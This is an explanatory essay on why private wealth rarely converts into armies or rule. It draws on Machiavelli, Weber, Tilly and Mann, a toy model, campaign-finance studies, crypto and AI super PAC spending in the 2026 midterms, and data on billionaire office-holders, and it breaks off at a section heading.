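# Historical limits on converting private wealth into political and military control

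## What it means to turn money into control

Private wealth has long been one route to public power. Merchants have lent to kings, landowners have filled parliaments, companies have lobbied the officials who regulate them, and owners of large fortunes have occasionally paid for armies. Rich people and companies have often bought influence over governments and sometimes bought office. They have rarely bought armies that could hold out against a working state, and have even more rarely come to govern a territory. The best-known exception is the British East India Company, a trading firm that ended up ruling much of India.

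The largest fortunes now match the annual military budgets of great powers. On 1 December 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, was worth $890 billion and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, $377 billion, according to the Forbes ranking in InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). In 2025 the United States spent $954 billion on its armed forces, China an estimated $336 billion and Russia an estimated $190 billion, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets. On paper, Musk could fund the Russian military for more than four and a half years, but neither he nor Bezos has the power to command troops, levy taxes or order arrests.

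The difference between stocks and flows explains part of the puzzle. A fortune is a stock, which its owner can spend once, while a military budget is a flow, which a government renews every year, mostly from taxes. The ten richest people together own about $2.8 trillion, and world military spending in 2025 was $2.887 trillion, so the ten could pay for the world's armed forces for a little under a year and would then have nothing left. The US Congress, by contrast, has already approved more than $1 trillion in military spending for 2026, as SIPRI's Nan Tian noted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. Comparisons between companies and countries often confuse stocks with flows too. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, a study of AI companies and governments, observe that firms like Google, Amazon and OpenAI have valuations above the GDP of many small countries. But a valuation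 is what investors would pay today for all of a company's future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in a single year.

The rest of the puzzle concerns what money can buy, and from whom.

### Wealth, revenue and four kinds of control

*Wealth* means the assets a person or company owns. *Revenue* is the money coming in each year. Neither is the same as cash the owner can spend at will, and for the largest fortunes the difference is big. Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026 (Gulf News, *Elon Musk's $1 trillion fortune*, 2026) but had fallen below the mark by early August (Di Baldo, *Elon musk non è più trilionario, ma è ancora davanti a tutti*, 2026). He was above it again in early October (Burleigh, *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, 2026) and below it by December.

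Share prices drive most of these swings. *Las 10 personas más ricas del mundo en noviembre de 2026* (Martignoni, 2026) reports that a fall in technology shares took $273 billion off the fortunes of the leading billionaires in a single month. That is more than Russia spends on its military in a year. An owner who sold shares on that scale to fund a political project would push the price down and lose votes in the company with each voting share sold. Borrowing against the shares avoids the sale, but the lender can demand repayment if the price falls.

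On the other side of the exchange stand four kinds of control. The table runs from the easiest to buy to the hardest.

| Kind of control | Meaning | Who has to go along |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The ability to shift decisions that someone else has the authority to make | The official, legislator or voter who decides |
| Office | A public post, with the authority that law attaches to it | Voters, or whoever makes the appointment |
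| Coercion | The use or credible threat of organised force to make people comply | Armed people who will obey at risk to themselves |
| Rule | Lasting authority to tax, make law and command force over a population | Soldiers, officials, judges, tax collectors and most of the population |

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, a definition that Singh and Reuel quote. The four kinds of control meet very different amounts of resistance. A donor who wants a clause in a tax bill needs a handful of legislators, who may lose little by agreeing. A candidate needs a majority, and the winner holds only the powers of the office until the term ends. A soldier who obeys a private paymaster's order to act against the government risks death or a treason trial. A ruler needs thousands of officials and millions of subjects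 to keep obeying year after year.

This order is rough. A few armed guards cost less than a seat in a national parliament, and a mayor's office in a small town costs less than real influence over a great power's foreign policy. But for control over the same country, influence costs less than office, and office costs less than an army that could overthrow the government.

### Why gold does not simply become soldiers

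"Money is the sinews of war" was already a common saying in the early sixteenth century, when Niccolò Machiavelli disputed it in *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*. He argued that gold is not enough to find good soldiers, but good soldiers are enough to find gold. He retells the story of Croesus, the king of Lydia, who showed the Athenian Solon his treasure and asked how powerful he seemed. Solon answered that the treasure made him no more powerful, since someone with more iron could come and take it. In another of Machiavelli's stories, a king of Macedonia displayed his gold and silver to envoys from the Gauls to frighten them. The Gauls, who had all but agreed to peace, broke it off and took the gold. The king's wealth made him weaker because it raised the reward for attacking him without improving his defence.

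Machiavelli allows that money is necessary "in a secondary place", and he discusses the hardest case for his thesis. A Spartan king ran short of money, feared that his army would desert, and lost a battle he fought too early. Had he waited a few more days, news of Alexander the Great's death would have reached Greece and he would have won without fighting. Machiavelli replies that hunger or the approach of enemy reinforcements can also push a commander into a bad battle, so lack of money is only one of several such pressures. This refutes the claim that money is *the* sinew of war, but not the more modest claim that an army without money can lose a war it would otherwise have won.

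Machiavelli wrote when soldiers for hire were common. Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, explains why buying military force is different in a modern state. He defines a state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits, so a billionaire's bodyguards need a licence to carry weapons. Weber writes that this monopoly developed as monarchs took power from the nobles and other private holders who had owned the means of war, administration and finance. He compares the process to the way capitalist firms displaced independent craftsmen. A wealthy person therefore cannot buy a regiment from its officer, because the officer no longer owns it.

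Weber then argues that any ruler, to stay in power, needs material means, such as weapons, buildings and supplies, and a staff that obeys. Money covers the material means. The staff obeys partly because it believes the ruler has a right to command, and partly for pay and social honour. Weber calls the fear of losing pay and honour the final and decisive basis of the staff's solidarity with the ruler. This counts against the strict reading of Machiavelli, because it makes loyalty depend partly on wages. But an outsider who bids for the same staff can usually match only the wages. He cannot grant a commission, a pension that the courts will enforce, or the standing of a lawful servant of the state.

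In his essay on war making and state making, the historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that pursuing war forced European rulers to extract resources from the people under their control. It also led them to promote capital accumulation by those who could help them borrow and buy. National states emerged from the interaction of these activities, though no ruler was trying to build one. In later work he distinguished territorial monarchies and principalities, which relied on coercion, from city-states, which relied on capital. A third type, capitalized coercion, brought cities and their capital inside a territorial state and used them productively, and it eventually prevailed. On this account, money mattered enormously for war, as long as it reached someone who already had territory and troops.

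A later statistical test gives this some indirect support. *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* compares the central treasury revenues of eleven major European states, converted into silver, and finds support for an explanation that combines domestic political economy with competition between states. The data cover government revenue, so they are evidence about how states grew strong and only distantly about what a private fortune can do.

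In *The Sources of Social Power*, Michael Mann turned the separation of money and force into a general theory. He defines power as the capacity to get others to do things they would otherwise not do, and he identifies four sources of it: ideological, economic, military and political. Each has some autonomy, and none can determine the shape of a society alone. Mann also distinguishes authoritative power, in which someone commands and others knowingly obey, from diffuse power, which constrains people without anyone giving an order. Armies and governments work mainly by command, while economic power is typically more diffuse, especially in markets. A company that raises its prices changes what millions of people do, but this does not enable it to order any of them to fight. The company can give orders to its employees, but they can resign.

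The sociologist G. William Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, sets out four historical reasons Mann gives for keeping military and political power apart:

- The earliest states had little or no military capability.
- Most states in history did not control all the armed forces on their territory.
- Some armies made conquests without the control of the state they came from.
- Even an army that officially serves the state is usually a separate institution, and can overthrow the politicians.

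Coercion and rule have separate rows in the table above because an army can seize a capital without being able to govern the country, and a government can have full legal authority over an army that ignores it.

Domhoff also stresses that one kind of power can turn into another, and compares power to energy, which has no single basic form. The comparison is useful but limited, because engineers know how much energy a turbine loses and nobody has a similar figure for turning dollars into votes or battalions. The losses must also vary greatly by place, since Domhoff holds that economic power predominates in the United States but was always controlled by the state in Chinese history. Coroado, whom Singh and Reuel discuss, does not expect large technology companies to rule in place of states, because economic power does not necessarily aim to replace political power and may not be able to. She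 thinks their wealth may still give them great influence, letting them capture, subdue or at times ignore political institutions.

### The conversion rate

The *conversion rate* is how much extra influence, coercion or rule an extra unit of money buys in given circumstances. The rate can fall as a person spends more, so a first billion may buy a great deal of influence and the next almost none.

When the rate is low, the cause is usually a shortage of a *complementary asset*, which is something other than money that control also requires, such as loyal soldiers, legal authority, allies or territory. A toy model with two inputs, money and loyalty, illustrates the effect. It is only an illustration, because its numbers don't come from historical data and "loyalty" stands in for all the complementary assets.

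Suppose first that money and loyalty work only in fixed proportions, so that control equals whichever is smaller:

control = the smaller of money and loyalty

A magnate who can pay 10,000 soldiers, of whom only 2,000 would follow orders against their own government, has a usable force of 2,000. If the magnate becomes ten times richer and can pay 100,000, but the number who would follow such orders stays the same, the extra money adds no usable force because loyalty is the limit.

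That is the harshest case. Money can often make up for some missing loyalty, through better equipment, higher pay or closer supervision. A softer formula allows for this:

control = money^0.2 × loyalty^0.8

The exponents make loyalty count for much more than money, but money always adds something. The table holds loyalty at 1 and raises only money. Its last column shows the conversion rate under the softer formula, as a share of the rate's starting value.

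| Money | Control, fixed proportions | Control, softer formula | Conversion rate, softer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | about 1.6 | about 16% |
| 100 | 1 | about 2.5 | about 2.5% |

Ten times the money gives about 1.6 times the control, and a hundred times the money gives about 2.5 times. A buyer would need 32 times as much money to double control with money alone. About 2.4 times the loyalty would also double it.

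The result depends on the assumption that the amount of loyalty stays fixed while money grows. If loyalty were instead for sale at a fixed price in any quantity, a buyer with ten times the money could have ten times as much of both inputs, which in the softer formula gives ten times the control. Whether loyalty can be bought therefore matters more than the exponents. This is also why the prospect of *singularly loyal AI*, an AI system built to obey one person or small group rather than the law or an institution, is relevant to the whole subject.

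Real cases depart from the model in at least two ways. First, control often doesn't grow in proportion to spending, which may buy nothing for a long time and then a great deal at once. A coup with nine-tenths of the force it needs, for example, usually fails and lands its plotters in prison. Second, what a given sum buys in an election or a war depends on how much the other side spends, and an opponent with tax revenue can keep spending.

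### Two traps in reading the cases

History is the main evidence on conversion rates, but it is easy to misread because successful seizures of power become famous, while failed ones often leave only a line in a court record or nothing at all. Suppose that 1,000 rich people try to take over a government and ten succeed. If chroniclers record every success but only one failure in a hundred, a later reader will find about twenty cases and conclude that half of such attempts work, when the true rate is 1%. Even a complete list of attempts would overstate the power of money, because most of the rich people who thought their chances were poor never tried.

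Selection can also favour failures. Machiavelli's chapter is largely a list of rich powers that lost: Darius against Alexander, Duke Charles against the Swiss, and the Venetians despite their full treasury. A fair test would also need the wars that the richer side won. Similarly, a favour that a donor wins in a private conversation may never be recorded, which would lead historians to count too few successes. The famous cases probably exaggerate how often money buys armies and rule, and may well understate how often it buys influence.

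More cases would help, but few are truly separate. Domhoff, following Mann, points out that large societies have been in contact with one another for thousands of years, and that comparisons between distant eras involve very different levels of power. Case studies can show how a conversion worked and what it needed, but they are poor evidence of how often one would succeed.

Power can also produce wealth, so it is a mistake to assume that the money came first. In Machiavelli's account, frightened neighbours brought gold to the camps of the Romans, who had not used gold to buy their victories. Weber lists booty, the spoils of office and "politically determined profits" among the rewards that followers get from a leader's power. Tilly describes rulers who helped to enrich the people who lent to them. In each of these cases, the rich and the powerful would often be the same people even if money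 had bought no power.

Whether the money or the power came first is only a limited guide to which caused the other, because people who expect to hold power attract investors and gifts before they have it. A better check is the counterfactual that Mann finds in every causal claim. If A caused B, then B would not have happened without A, unless some other cause was also present. For any rich and powerful person, we can therefore ask whether they would have gained the power without the money, and whether they would have had the money without the power. A fortune that collapses when a ruler cancels a monopoly or a contract probably owed a good deal to power from the start. One that the ruler has to confiscate is harder to classify, since it could have begun with or without the help of power.

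## What political spending buys in elections and legislatures

Influence over legislation is easier to study than the other kinds of control that money can buy, at least in the United States, where campaigns and outside groups must report what they spend. Companies sought favours from legislators long before such reports existed, as the East India Company did in the British Parliament, but modern American records let researchers compare spending with results.

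Donors can give money directly to candidates, up to a legal limit, and companies can hire lobbyists to press their case with officials. Since 2010, donors have also been able to fund *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

### The steps between a donation and a law

A donor who wants a new law has to get through five stages, and each has its own obstacle.

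1. Candidate selection: few people vote in party primaries, and the candidates all share a party label, so advertising can make an unknown name familiar. It does less when a rival has equal funding or a well-known backer.
2. The general election: most voters already prefer one party, which leaves few for advertising to move.
3. Access: a donation or a well-connected lobbyist can secure a meeting. Opponents can get meetings too, and a legislator who listens may still disagree.
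4. Drafting: lobbyists can supply the wording of a clause, and busy staff may accept it. This works best while nobody else is paying attention.
5. Votes: a bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 senators, and the president's signature. A donor who has won over one legislator has one vote out of 535.

The losses multiply from stage to stage. Suppose a donor spends $10 million on a House race and lifts the favoured candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the two candidates would vote differently on the donor's bill, and a 2% chance that a single vote decides it. The spending then raises the chance of the law by

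0.05 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0006

or 0.06 percentage points. The gamble breaks even only if the law is worth about $17 billion to the donor. These numbers are invented, and 2% is generous for a single vote. Some laws are worth that much to a whole industry, but very few are worth it to one firm. A lobbyist who slips a clause into a bill that will pass anyway avoids most of this multiplication.

### Tullock's puzzle

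In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending was then about $200 million, while the public spending and regulation supposedly for sale were worth hundreds of billions. If donations bought policy that cheaply, investors should have kept donating more until the return fell to that of an ordinary investment.

*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) showed that the gap was still there three decades later. Candidates, parties and organisations raised and spent $3 billion in the 2000 elections, when the federal budget was $2 trillion. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. Legal limits do not explain the gap. Companies and unions give to candidates through political action committees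 (PACs), each of which could give a candidate up to $10,000 per two-year cycle. Only 4% of PAC contributions came near that limit, and 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC at all.

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most donors give to politics as a form of consumption, much like giving to charity, rather than as an investment. About 21 million Americans gave money in the 2000 elections, on average around $115 each, which is too little to buy anyone a private favour. If giving is consumption, donations should grow with people's incomes, rather than with the size of government as they would if donors were investing. The data fit the first prediction better. Campaign spending showed no trend as a share of national income between 1976 and 2000, and an earlier version of the paper, *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (2003), reports no appreciable rise relative to GDP in more than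 a century. Even 94 top executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05% of their annual pay to politics, close to the 0.04% of national income that went to campaigns overall.

Older evidence on political spending is partly out of date. In 2000, before super PACs existed, PACs spent only $20 million on independent campaigning. In the 2026 midterms, the 20 largest donors put roughly $2 billion into federal races (Mesa, 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*). Elon Musk gave more than $445 million, nearly three times as much as the next donor.

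But $445 million is about 0.05% of Musk's $890 billion fortune, equivalent to a household worth $200,000 donating $100. The executives' 0.05% is a share of yearly income rather than wealth, so the two percentages aren't comparable. A donation large enough to dominate an election can be trivial to the donor, so a poor return may not stop the spending.

### What donations do to votes in Congress

If donations buy laws, they should affect how legislators vote. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on PAC contributions and recorded votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's side.

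One in four is still more than chance would produce. However, most of these studies have two weaknesses that could make donations appear to influence votes when they do not. Groups tend to give to legislators who already agree with them, so a friendly voting record may be the reason for the donation. Some donations are also rewards for votes already cast.

To deal with the first problem, Ansolabehere and colleagues ran their own test on House members from 1978 to 1994. They used the 0-to-100 score that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gives each member for voting its way. After controlling for the member's party and the district's political leaning, they found that an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs went with a rise of at most 2 points, and an extra $50,000 from labour unions went with a change of 6 points. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the score by more than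 30 points.

They then compared each member only with himself or herself in other years:

score = member's own average + effect of the year + b × corporate money + c × labour money

Here b is the number of points the score moves for each extra $10,000 of corporate money. Each member is now compared only with their own average, so a member who always votes with business and always gets business money no longer counts as evidence. The estimate of b falls to 0.02, so another $60,000 is associated with a change of about a tenth of a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The labour effect disappears as well.

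This is good evidence that ordinary, capped donations rarely change how a legislator votes on bills that the Chamber cares about. Members want to be re-elected, and for that they depend far more on their party and voters than on any one PAC, which they can replace with other donors. But the test covers only recorded votes on bills already written, so it would miss the influence of a donor who got a sentence added in committee or kept a bill from reaching the floor.

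### Where small sums have gone a long way

Campaign contributions may have saved the sugar subsidy in 1985, when the House voted 267 to 146 to keep it. The economist Thomas Stratmann, whose work Ansolabehere and colleagues discuss, estimated that a $3,000 contribution from a sugar PAC almost certainly secured a yes vote, and that without the contributions the subsidy would have lost 203 to 210. At $3,000 each, the 64 additional yes votes would have cost $192,000. The subsidy transferred about $1.1 billion a year from consumers to sugar producers and processors, or more than $5 billion over five years. If the estimate is right, each dollar contributed returned about $26,000 to the industry over that period.

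A later study, *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009), found a smaller but still large return on lobbying for a one-off tax break in a 2004 law. The break let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of about 5% instead of the normal 35%. The firms that lobbied for it saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

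This figure may overstate the return on lobbying, because it credits lobbying with the whole saving, though Congress might have passed the break anyway. It also comes from a campaign that succeeded, and firms that lobby for a clause and fail get nothing back. But even if only one such campaign in a hundred worked, and the others cost just as much, the average return would still be $2.20 per dollar. The $220 is also an average, so it doesn't measure the return on extra spending, and another million dollars of lobbying adds nothing once the clause is in the law.

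With both sugar and the tax break, a few firms stood to gain a great deal, the cost to each consumer or taxpayer was small, and few voters would have changed their vote over either. A legislator could therefore help the firms at little political risk. The limited number of such bargains also helps explain Tullock's puzzle, because a firm can't get a hundred tax holidays by spending a hundred times as much.

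### Persuading voters

Spending is much less likely to sway voters in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In this kind of experiment, a campaign randomly chooses which voters receive a visit, call or leaflet, and researchers compare how contacted and uncontacted voters voted or planned to vote. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

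They found two exceptions. Contact could persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify people who might switch. It could also do so months before election day, but that effect faded. Party loyalty probably explains the zero effect elsewhere, because voters who know each candidate's party already have most of what they need to decide. Contact had more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where the party label doesn't settle the choice. The zero effect applies to persuasion, and campaigns can still gain by getting their own supporters to vote. The evidence on television advertising is thinner.

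Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million to elect Brad Schimel, a conservative, to the Wisconsin Supreme Court in April 2025. The election would decide whether liberals or conservatives held the court's majority. Schimel still lost to the liberal Susan Crawford by about ten points. The ballot carried no party labels, which should have made advertising more influential, but both parties campaigned openly for their candidate. Crawford's side was well funded too, and the race cost about $100 million in all, a record for an American judicial election. Her supporters also made Musk an issue, so some of his spending may have helped her.

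Weeks later Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending. By October 2026, Mesa reports, he had spent more than his total for 2024, when he helped Donald Trump return to the presidency. He put more than $200 million of that spending into the Texas Senate race to support the Republican Ken Paxton. Paxton lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988. PBS News' *Elon Musk gambled $445 million to boost Republicans in the midterms* (2026) called Musk's return on investment the worst of the midterms.

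The Texas figures also show why it is risky to infer the effect of money from election results. In the third quarter Talarico raised $64 million and Paxton $18 million. Outside groups compensated by spending about $239 million on advertising for Paxton, in a race where total ad spending passed $500 million. Donors send the most money to candidates in trouble, so heavy spending and defeat will often occur together even if each dollar helps a little. Still, $200 million was not enough to save a weak candidate in a bad year, in a state Trump had carried by double digits.

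### Crypto and AI money in the 2026 midterms

The cryptocurrency and AI industries have made the largest corporate use of this method. Fairshake, the main network of crypto super PACs, became prominent in 2024, when the industry spent about $40 million on the Ohio Senate race and Sherrod Brown, a Democratic critic of crypto, lost his seat. AI companies and investors copied Fairshake's approach and split into two camps. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

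The writer Molly White tracks political spending by crypto and AI groups through federal filings. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), White put the total at about $250 million, with crypto groups spending $170.5 million and AI groups $79 million. The table compares their largest expenditures with Musk's.

| Contest | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate | Over $200 million from Musk for Ken Paxton | Paxton lost |
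| Ohio Senate | Over $64 million from crypto groups for Jon Husted and against Sherrod Brown | Husted lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million from Public First for Alex Bores; over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him | Bores lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $13.5 million from Fairshake against Dan Osborn | Osborn lost |
| Illinois Senate, Democratic primary | Over $10 million from Fairshake against Juliana Stratton | Stratton won |
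| Kentucky Senate, Republican primary | Nearly $8 million from crypto groups for Andy Barr; $10 million from Musk for Nate Morris | Barr won |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million from AI and data-centre groups for Darline Graham | Graham lost |

By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which crypto and AI groups had spent money. The side they backed had lost nine, won two and split one (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Bill Huizenga, whom Fairshake supported, also later lost Michigan's 4th District, and Aaron Flint, whom Leading the Future had backed with $590,000, conceded Montana's 1st (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

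Fairshake's own account is much more favourable. A spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, used a slightly different count and separated the races by competitiveness. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. A donor can achieve a high win rate by backing likely winners, so only the competitive races give much evidence of the money's effect.

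Even those races are weaker evidence than nine losses out of twelve suggests. All nine losing candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took both chambers of Congress. The same national mood affected every race, so the losses are closer to one test than to nine. Ohio offers a better comparison because the industry opposed Brown there twice. He lost in 2024, when it spent about $40 million, but won in 2026, when it spent $64 million. Over $40 million of the 2026 money went to support Husted and $24 million to attack Brown (Grigera Naón 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). The industry took credit for Brown's 2024 loss, but the national swing between the two years evidently mattered more than the increase in spending.

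AI super PACs' spending in South Carolina may have hurt the candidate they backed. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

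#### The New York primary

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, was the most revealing contest for AI money. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

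Leading the Future could claim a victory, since it had kept a prominent advocate of regulation out of Congress while spending about half as much as its rival. But the AI groups were not the only big spenders. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind Lasher. Lasher also had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, a complementary asset that neither AI network could buy. And Lasher campaigned on AI safety himself, so the nomination still went to an advocate of regulation.

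The Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler was the second most expensive House primary on record, after one in Kentucky the same year, according to AdImpact figures in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*. Much of the AI industry's money went to opposing sides and cancelled out. An industry divided over what it wants will buy less influence than its total spending suggests.

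#### How much went to competitive races

Published figures on where the money went seem to contradict each other. White found that 72% of it, or $179.9 million, went to 44 competitive contests. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), found that only 5% went to contested general-election races.

Both can be right, because they count different things. White's figure includes primaries and covers both crypto and AI groups. Sledge's covers only AI groups, and its 5% counts only contested general elections. The Ohio race made up 26% of White's total, but Sledge leaves it out because it was crypto money. White counts the New York race as competitive, but it falls outside Sledge's 5% because it was a primary. Sledge also published five days before the election, when some money was still to come.

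Crypto groups spent huge sums on a few races in November, whereas the two AI networks largely avoided close races after spending $50.7 million in the primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that primary spending was for or against Bores. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

### Fear, early selection and obscure clauses

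People who believe money rules Congress can reply that super PACs have influence even when their candidates lose. In their view, super PACs work by frightening incumbents, choosing candidates before most voters pay attention, and getting clauses into bills that nobody notices. General election results would show little of this influence.

When legislators believe a threat to spend against them, donors can get their way without spending the money. After Brown's defeat in 2024, Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The following year Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a crypto law that the industry wanted. Fear may have helped, though so did a friendly president. But in September 2026 the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, the industry's main remaining goal, even though Fairshake's reputation was intact and the crypto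 groups had amassed about $260 million. This suggests that fear alone was not enough to move the Senate.

The super PACs' threat has since weakened. White argues that much of their leverage came from lawmakers' fear of them, and Brown's return gave other lawmakers a reason to be less afraid. Crypto lobbyists who tried to repair relations with Democrats after the election met resentment, according to a Politico passage quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026). For a time, the Ohio spending may have reduced the industry's political influence, because it antagonized the party that will run the next Congress. Some fear will remain even though Brown won, because few incumbents would want to face $64 million of attacks and opposing advertisements.

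The argument from early selection has better support. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) reported in May that crypto and AI groups had largely succeeded in lifting their preferred candidates in House primaries. White, in *Election results*, counts 88 seats where these groups spent money in primaries or runoffs, and finds that they achieved their goal in 80. Many of those were easy wins, so the money in hard contests is again the better guide. White's figures for crypto groups make the comparison possible:

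| Stage | Spent on winners | Spent on losers | Share on winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive primaries and runoffs | $30.8 million | about $17.8 million | about 64% |
| General elections, competitive or long-shot | $13.5 million | $69.5 million | about 16% |

The gap fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that persuasion is easier where party labels give no guidance. But it overstates this difference, because a national swing to the Democrats hurts Republican candidates in November but cannot decide a Republican primary. Groups can also choose to back primary candidates who are already gaining ground.

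Spending in primaries can also fail. In Illinois, Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, and crypto groups spent millions more on her main rivals, Fortune (2026) reported. She won the nomination and then the Senate seat. In Kentucky, Nate Morris had $10 million from Musk but lost to a candidate with nearly $8 million of crypto money. Helping to choose a nominee matters most in safe seats, where the primary in effect picks the member of Congress. In a swing seat the favoured nominee can still lose, as Laurie Buckhout did in North Carolina after Leading the Future had helped her through the primary. A donor whose candidate wins has still helped elect only one legislator, who will face the same pressure from party and voters as any other.

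Election results cannot show whether money buys obscure clauses in legislation. For these, the sugar subsidy and the 2004 tax break are the best evidence that money can buy far more than it costs. The same industries that spent $250 million on elections may well have won small favours in committee that no reporter has found. But their main goals are poorly suited to this method, because a national AI rulebook that cancels state laws, or a new legal framework for digital assets, affects many organised interests and draws newspaper coverage. Data centres are already on the ballot. As an industry grows, it has more money to spend on lobbying, but its goals also become harder to hide.

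## When the very rich take office themselves

Very rich people who take office no longer have to rely on a politician to act for them, and they gain powers that no donation can buy. But in democracies, few of them ever run for office.

### Why an owner would want the job

Taking office gives the very rich legal authority over officials, who can ignore a donor's request but must obey a minister's lawful order. Heads of government usually also choose the people who run the police, the tax service and the regulators. Those appointees then decide thousands of cases that the head of government never hears about.

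Some offices also protect their holders from prosecution. Silvio Berlusconi, the television owner who became Italy's prime minister, faced several criminal trials. In 2003 and 2008 his majority in parliament passed laws that suspended trials of the country's highest office-holders while they served. The Constitutional Court struck down both laws, but each had already delayed his cases.

Donors avoid the burdens of seeking and holding office. Candidates have to campaign and put up with public scrutiny, and winners may have to disclose their assets and place them in a blind trust, according to Good Authority's *Trump is filling his cabinet with billionaires. We’re not surprised* (2024). A rich person who can rely on a friendly politician has little reason to accept these burdens.

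The choice therefore depends on how well politicians keep their bargains. Suppose a change in regulation is worth $500 million to an owner, and that running for office would cost $100 million more than funding someone else, counting lost time and privacy. If the politician keeps the bargain nine times in ten, relying on one costs the owner an average of

0.1 × $500 million = $50 million

and donating is the better choice. If the politician keeps it only four times in ten, the expected loss is $300 million, and running makes sense. The example flatters running, because it assumes that the owner would win and could then deliver the change alone.

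### How often billionaires hold office

In *Billionaire Politicians*, Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2023) looked up the political careers of all 2,072 people on a Forbes list of the world's billionaires. They counted formal posts a person had held or sought, from town mayor to president, including cabinet jobs and ambassadorships. Advisory roles did not count, so Warren Buffett, who advised Arnold Schwarzenegger's campaign for governor of California, is not a billionaire politician in their data. They also excluded 37 people who had worked in politics before they became rich, because they were studying wealth that led to office.

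They found that 242 of the 2,072, or 11.7%, had sought or held office. All but eight of the 242 had held a post at some point. The rate varies enormously between countries:

| Country or territory | Billionaires | Sought or held office | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Germany | 118 | 4 | 3.4% |
| United States | 569 | 21 | 3.7% |
| India | 105 | 7 | 6.7% |
| Russia | 94 | 20 | 21.3% |
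| Hong Kong | 68 | 21 | 30.9% |
| Mainland China | 319 | 116 | 36.4% |

China accounts for almost half of the billionaire politicians. Without it, the worldwide rate falls to about 7%.

Whether these rates are high depends on the comparison. *The great power gap* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Oxfam's estimate that billionaires are 4,000 times more likely to hold office than ordinary people. The multiple is so large mainly because hardly anyone holds office. Krcmaric and colleagues instead compare billionaires with Americans in law, business, education and community activism, the fields that produce most politicians. Even among people in those fields who had considered running, fewer than 4% ran. That is well below 11.7% but about the same as the 3.7% for American billionaires, which is the closer comparison. American billionaires still look somewhat more political than people in those fields,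 since the 3.7% includes billionaires who never considered running.

Billionaires who do run usually win. In the dataset, they won 158 of the 198 direct elections they entered, or 80%. Krcmaric and colleagues note that an average candidate would have a 50% chance in a two-candidate race and less in a more crowded one. They credit the billionaires' success to their campaign funds, their media companies and their freedom to wait for a promising race.

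The last of these inflates the win rate, much as backing favourites inflated Fairshake's. The dataset also counts every term as a separate office, so one popular incumbent can account for several wins. The French aircraft manufacturer Serge Dassault held or ran for 16 posts. And in countries with little independent press, researchers are more likely to miss a failed candidacy than a successful one. The 80% win rate is good evidence that billionaires can get elected, but it doesn't measure how much their money improved their chances.

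### Why autocracies have more billionaire politicians

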